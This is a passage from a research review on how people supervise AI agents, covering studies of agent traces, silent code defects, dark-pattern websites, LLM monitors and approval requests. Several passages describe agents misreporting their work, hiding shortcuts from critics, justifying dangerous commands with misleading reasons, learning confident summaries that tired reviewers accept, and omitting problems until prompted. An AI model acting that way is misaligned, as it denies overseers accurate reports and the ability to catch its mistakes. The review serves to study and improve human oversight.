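Tan and colleagues found that misleading feedback reduced the benefit of their method, but the agent still did better than before training even when the rate of misleading feedback was 0.8, the highest they tested. They had trained the agent for only 20 steps. The marking scheme used the task and the agent's first attempt as well as the user's feedback, which can correct some of the user's mistakes.

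Errors do more harm when they are consistent or when the agent cannot discard them. Blakeman and Mareschal gave some new agents key decisions from an expert that was only partly trained. These agents learned quickly at first but usually ended up with lower rewards than agents given decisions from the fully trained expert. The decisions stayed fixed during training, so the agents could not replace them with better ones. According to *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey of methods that learn from language, training on critiques can teach a model to follow them even when they are wrong. If the critiques penalise a model's written reasoning, they may also teach it to hide its shortcuts.

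Rewards cannot correct a wrong explanation that fits every training case. If a teacher always names the yellow sign as the reason for a detour, and every wet floor in training has a sign, the delivery robot will earn full rewards while learning to avoid signs instead of wet floors.

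## Do explanations help people catch the mistakes of agents that work for them?

People who give a task to a language-model agent often come back to finished work, by which time the agent may have opened thirty web pages or edited a dozen files. They can check for mistakes using the agent's plan, a list of its steps with stated reasons, a summary and perhaps a few requests for approval. Unlike participants in most fault-finding tests, they don't know whether there is a mistake to find. They also delegated the task to save time, so checking the work has to take less time than doing it.

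For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers about how they supervise coding agents. Twelve of the developers worked at the researchers' own company. The developers set limits in advance, planned the work with the agent, watched it run and reviewed the result. They also took shortcuts, such as treating passed tests as a guarantee that the code was correct.

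### What people miss in a full trace

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm who had some experience with agents. The agent's trace shows its plan, each action and the reason for it, summaries of groups of actions, and screenshots.

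In the first study, people ran three tasks at once and could correct the agent while it worked. The final result was wrong in one of nine completed attempts to order a pizza, five of ten attempts to collect tuna recipes, and ten of twelve attempts to compare an aquarium's annual passes with daily tickets. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Three people noticed, but none of them got the correct answer.

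Participants found the trace long and repetitive, and it could also be wrong or incomplete. In the failed pizza order, the log recorded three added items when the browser showed two, and the participant believed the log. The aquarium charges Washington residents a different price, and the agent left a box unticked because it assumed that the family lived elsewhere. A list of actions doesn't show that choice. Only two people noticed it, one because the agent had asked about it and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment.

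### Three shorter displays

For the second study, the researchers designed three summaries of finished runs. The Flowchart showed the agent's main steps as connected boxes. The Citation display was a short written justification with phrases linked to screenshots. The Specification listed the task's requirements, each ticked or unticked, and the assumptions behind the answer, for example that a family buying museum memberships would bring no guests. The full trace was also always available.

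| Display | Correct judgements when the agent was wrong | Correct judgements overall | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 57% | 6.5 minutes |
| Citation | 52% | 63% | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | 65% | 77% | 8.7 minutes |

Each display came with its own three tasks, so some of these differences may be due to harder questions. But people who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable, which may explain why the Flowchart did worst. An agent can visit the right pages in a sensible order and still misread a price on one of them, and a flowchart hides that kind of error.

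The Specification had the opposite weakness, in that some people could not see how its separate items fitted together. Participants went back to the full trace eight times with it, compared with four for the Flowchart and two for the Citation display. One participant still preferred it because it was the only display that showed what the agent had failed to find.

### Faster checks, but no more errors caught

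The final design attached the Specification to the trace. Each requirement had a green tick, a yellow question mark if the agent had found too little information, or a red cross if the evidence contradicted it. Clicking a requirement or assumption led to the relevant passage and screenshot. Twelve new participants judged four answers with this design and four with the ordinary trace. Half of the answers were wrong.

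Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report the differences as Hedges' g, which expresses a difference between two averages in units of the typical spread of the results:

g = J × (M₁ − M₂) / s

M₁ and M₂ are the averages with the new and the ordinary display, s is the standard deviation, and J is a number slightly below 1 that corrects a tendency of small samples to exaggerate effects. When people caught a wrong answer, they took 229.6 seconds on average with the new design and 270.8 with the ordinary trace, and s was about 61.7. This gives

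g = 0.97 × (229.6 − 270.8) / 61.7 = −0.65

By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

| Measure | Ordinary trace | New design | Hedges' g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time taken when people caught an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Confidence when people missed an error (1–7) | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

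With only 12 people, these intervals are very wide. The data are consistent with anything from a large time saving to a slight delay, and from a moderate loss of accuracy to a large gain. The effect on false confidence could be anywhere from close to zero to very large. The intervals are also rough, because the calculations for time and confidence treat the answers as independent, although the same person often gave several.

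The published averages imply that people caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers whether they used the ordinary trace or the new design. The small gain in accuracy came from two correct answers that people had rejected with the ordinary trace. So the new design helped people find the same number of errors sooner, but they were also more confident about the 11 they missed.

The ticks may have contributed to this. The researchers prepared them by hand from the agent's account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly reported as met got a green tick. People could also use the browser freely, and many did the task themselves, which may have hidden a benefit of the new design. Several said they would not put in that much effort in everyday life.

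### Code that passes its checks

A larger experiment from October 2026 varied the kind of mistake and kept the display the same. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six short Python tasks and an agent that wrote the code. Two solutions were correct, two had a visible failure, and two had a silent defect that passed the task's automatic checks. Participants were told that these checks covered only basic functions. They could read the code, run it with their own examples and question the agent.

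Participants readily identified the visible failures, as expected, because a comment beside the failed checks pointed out the problem and nobody could move on until the checks passed. They fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects (39%). In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed the defect (79%), they rated their confidence that the code met all requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their confidence was only slightly higher when they had fixed the defect.

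Most people did try to check. In one task, the agent's code added up a member's charges but ignored refunds when it should have subtracted them. Running the supplied example again would not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. The researchers traced how far people got with each silent defect:

| Stage | Cases out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did more than run the required checks | 65 |
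| Checked something specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that revealed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Two more defects were fixed in other ways. The largest drop is between the first two rows, where people reran an existing example or asked the agent for a general check of its work. An explanation of how the code works might not have helped them much. A message such as "No test so far includes a refund" would have shown them where to look. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that future systems highlight untested requirements, but they did not try this.

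People fixed 28% of the silent defects in the first half of the session and 51% in the second, after seeing how their first three solutions had done. They checked no more often than before, but their checks were better targeted. A visible failure also seemed to make people more alert for a short time. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct solution came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so it is weak evidence.

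Knowledge of the subject probably matters too. The seven advanced programmers fixed 57% of the silent defects, while the six beginners fixed 17%, though both groups were small. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

### Supervising an agent on manipulative websites

Some mistakes start with the website's design. Dark patterns are designs that steer people into choices they would not otherwise make, such as a pre-ticked box or important terms placed where few people look. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, built 16 websites, each with one dark pattern. Their 22 participants did eight tasks themselves and watched recordings of OpenAI's agent Operator doing the other eight. They could let a recording continue, which counted as approval, or skip the task.

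People avoided the trick more often as supervisors than on their own in ten of the 16 tasks, equally often in four and less often in two. The paper counts the ties as improvements, for a total of 14. With harmful default settings, avoidance rose from 33% to 80%. When a site falsely suggested that users had to register, avoidance fell from 40% to 25%. Each of these percentages is based on about 11 people.

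Much of the supervisors' success was due to the agent. In an earlier test without supervisors, Operator avoided 11 of the tricks by itself, and supervisors' avoidance rates on those 11 were all above 90%. On the other five, Operator had stopped to ask the user, which helps only if the user can see what is wrong. Supervisors did worst on those five, with avoidance rates from 25% to 82%.

Supervisors also noticed less manipulation, reporting none in 66% of cases, compared with 59% when they worked alone. Several had looked only at the product the agent selected. One said that after the agent clicked on an item, "I did not even see other ones." Thirteen of the 22 had to guess why the agent had made its choices. With a stated reason, they would not have had to guess, but it might also have kept their attention on the chosen product. Another participant asked for the top three options instead,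 which would at least have shown the alternatives.

### Evidence for the decisions that matter

If a full trace is too long and a summary hides errors, an agent could show people only the decisions that could change the result, with the evidence for each. Suppose an agent analyses a survey and drops all incomplete records. This may be sensible, but it changes which population the results describe, so the user should know about it. The hundreds of other, routine steps can stay in the log.

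Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, use a second language model, the monitor, to pick out such decisions. To help it, they organise the record into an Evidence-Grounded Behavior Graph:

1. A program divides the record into pieces of evidence and keeps the original wording and location of each.
2. It combines the pieces into behaviours. In a trace, a behaviour links a demand, the action taken and the response. In program code, it links a condition, an operation and a result.
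3. It groups related behaviours, such as all the work on one subtask, and connects groups where the record contains an explicit link.
4. It arranges the graph for reading. For a trace, it keeps the original order and separates the current subtask from earlier ones. For code, it starts with the parts that match the task description and adds their direct neighbours.

In symbols,

G = F(X), V = P(G, Q), Y = M(Q, V)

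where X is the record, Q the user's requirements, G the graph, V the arranged evidence and Y the list of decisions for the user to verify. Building the graph (F) involves no language model, so this step cannot invent evidence. The monitor M makes the judgement and can still get it wrong.

The researchers tested eight models as monitors on a benchmark with three parts of 100 examples each. In the first, they deleted requirements from a task description, and the monitor had to find what the code did that the description no longer asked for. In the second, they changed the code's behaviour in ways that the existing tests did not detect. The third used real coding sessions in which a user later objected to something the agent had done, and the monitor saw only what came before the objection. The table gives averages over the eight models, on scales from 0 to 1.

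| Part of the benchmark | Finding the evidence, without and with the graph | Identifying the decision or change, without and with the graph |
|---|---|---|
| Missing requirements | 0.39 → 0.48 | 0.35 → 0.40 |
| Changed behaviour | 0.41 → 0.56 | 0.41 → 0.44 |
| Later objections by users | 0.51 → 0.56 | 0.42 → 0.47 |

The graph helped monitors find evidence more than it helped them understand it, and the difference was clearest for changed behaviour. A monitor may therefore point to the right lines of code but misdescribe what they do. In the real sessions, even monitors with the graph often found none of the key evidence. A user who reads only the flagged decisions will not see what the monitor missed.

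These scores measure models, and Sun and colleagues did not test whether people who receive the evidence make better judgements. The final design for Magentic-UI, which also linked claims to evidence, is a reason not to assume they do. Sun and colleagues also connected the graph to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, in five research tasks adapted from documented problems. With the graph, Codex disclosed issues that it had otherwise left out, such as a model having been trained on data meant for testing it. These five chosen cases show that the graph can help an agent disclose problems, but not how often it would.

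### What an approval request should show

An approval request asks the user to make one decision before the agent acts. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), some requests ask for permission without context, while others explain the risk or cover a whole plan. Most products show the raw command on a single line, which technical users can judge but others typically cannot.

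Even technical users may learn little from the command an agent asks to run. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a setup script, where the request looks routine but authorises whatever code the script contains. User review contributed to 105 of the study's 290 reports. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without asking, and 31 involved uninformative requests. The reports cover cases where something went wrong, so they don't show how often approval works.

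The agent usually writes the description of its own action, so it can give a calm reason for a dangerous command, and that reason may not be what led to the action. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) therefore recommends that the harness, the software that runs the agent's tools, show its own warning before the agent's words. For a request to delete files, the harness would first show the number of files and whether a backup exists, both of which it can check without relying on the agent.

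Fewer requests would also help. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) suggests that agents may not need to interrupt the user for steps that only read information, but may need confirmation before steps that change something. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, adds that requests could show whether the user can undo the action. It also warns that repeated approval may come from habit or fatigue rather than growing trust. An experiment can separate careful review from habit by mixing harmless and harmful requests. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) uses 11 actions that the task requires and 7 that overreach, so approving everything and refusing everything both count as failures.

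Users may need to explain themselves too. When a user refuses an action, agents typically look for another way to reach the same goal, which is useful if the user objected to the method but unwelcome if they objected to the goal. In the first Magentic-UI study, some participants wanted to propose an alternative when the agent asked for approval, but they could only answer yes or no.

### Do agents push people out of the loop?

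In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) doubt that better information will be enough for people to catch agents' mistakes. They build on the "irony of automation", the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 observation that the more a system does by itself, the less prepared its operator is to step in when it fails. An agent produces text faster than anyone can read it, and people who approve one harmless request after another stop paying attention. As they do less of the work themselves, they also lose the skill to judge it. If developers train agents on users' approvals, the agents may learn to write confident summaries that tired people accept.

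Mitchell and colleagues partly agree with the objection that this describes bad tools, and some of their remedies are tools. An interface could ask users to record their own view before they see the agent's, or ask at an important moment what evidence would change their mind. It could also group related changes so that people review them together. But Mitchell and colleagues argue that an explanation can be wrong, and that every explanation depends on the reader's attention and skill, which long use of agents weakens. They therefore also want employers to schedule breaks, have people practise without AI, and plant known errors to see whether reviewers catch them.

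The experiments support this argument's claim about attention. Supervisors of Operator looked at less of the page, and in the coding study, one correct result may have been enough to undo the effect of a warning. The evidence for a lasting loss of skill is weaker, because none of these experiments followed supervisors over months. In the coding study, people who often delegated work to agents found defects about as well as others did. The improvement in the second half of the session suggests that people can learn to review better when they find out what they missed, but users of real agents often don't find out.

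Some evidence suggests that the right question or counterargument also helps. In *Adjust for Trust* (2025), people made the most accurate decisions when they saw supporting explanations while their trust in an AI was low and counterarguments while it was high. They were getting advice on single questions. With an agent, the system would also have to decide which of many steps to argue against.

### Before, during or after the action

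*Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) notes that an agent could explain itself while planning, before carrying out the plan, after some or all of its actions, or at the very end. It calls the best timing an open research question.

Final actions, such as payments, need an explanation beforehand, but explaining the whole plan in advance is less reliable. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), users could edit an agent's plan before it started, but Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report that this did not lead to appropriate trust. A plan to compare aquarium prices won't show that a youth price is missing, because the agent discovers this only while carrying out the plan. Yet Mitchell and colleagues report that experienced developers treat a coding agent's plan as a faithful guide to what the agent will do.

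Explaining during the task can stop an early mistake from spreading. Suppose an agent takes 20 steps of one minute each and makes at most one mistake, which is equally likely at any step. If the user checks only at the end and redoes everything from the mistake onwards, the rework takes 10.5 minutes on average. An extra check after step 10 reduces this to 5.5 minutes. If half of all runs contain a mistake, the extra check saves an average of 2.5 minutes per run, so it is worthwhile if it takes less time than that. If the user notices only half of the early mistakes at the extra check and finds the rest at the end, the saving drops to 1.25 minutes.

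Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, used a more detailed model of this kind to choose when an agent should pause for the user to check its work. In their study with 48 people, tasks took 13.54% less time with these pauses than with a single check at the end, and 39 participants preferred the pauses. Checking every step would limit the damage further, but one person in the preliminary study said they would rather do the task themselves than check that often. The model minimises time and assumes that the user can repair a mistake, so it doesn't determine when an agent should ask about actions that can't be undone.

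An explanation given after the agent finishes can draw on the complete record without interrupting the user. It suits work that the user can still correct, such as a report or draft code, and it can show them how to word the next request more precisely. It also fits how people want to use agents. Most participants in the first Magentic-UI study wanted to leave the agent running and do something else, though one of them found it hard to get back into the task later.
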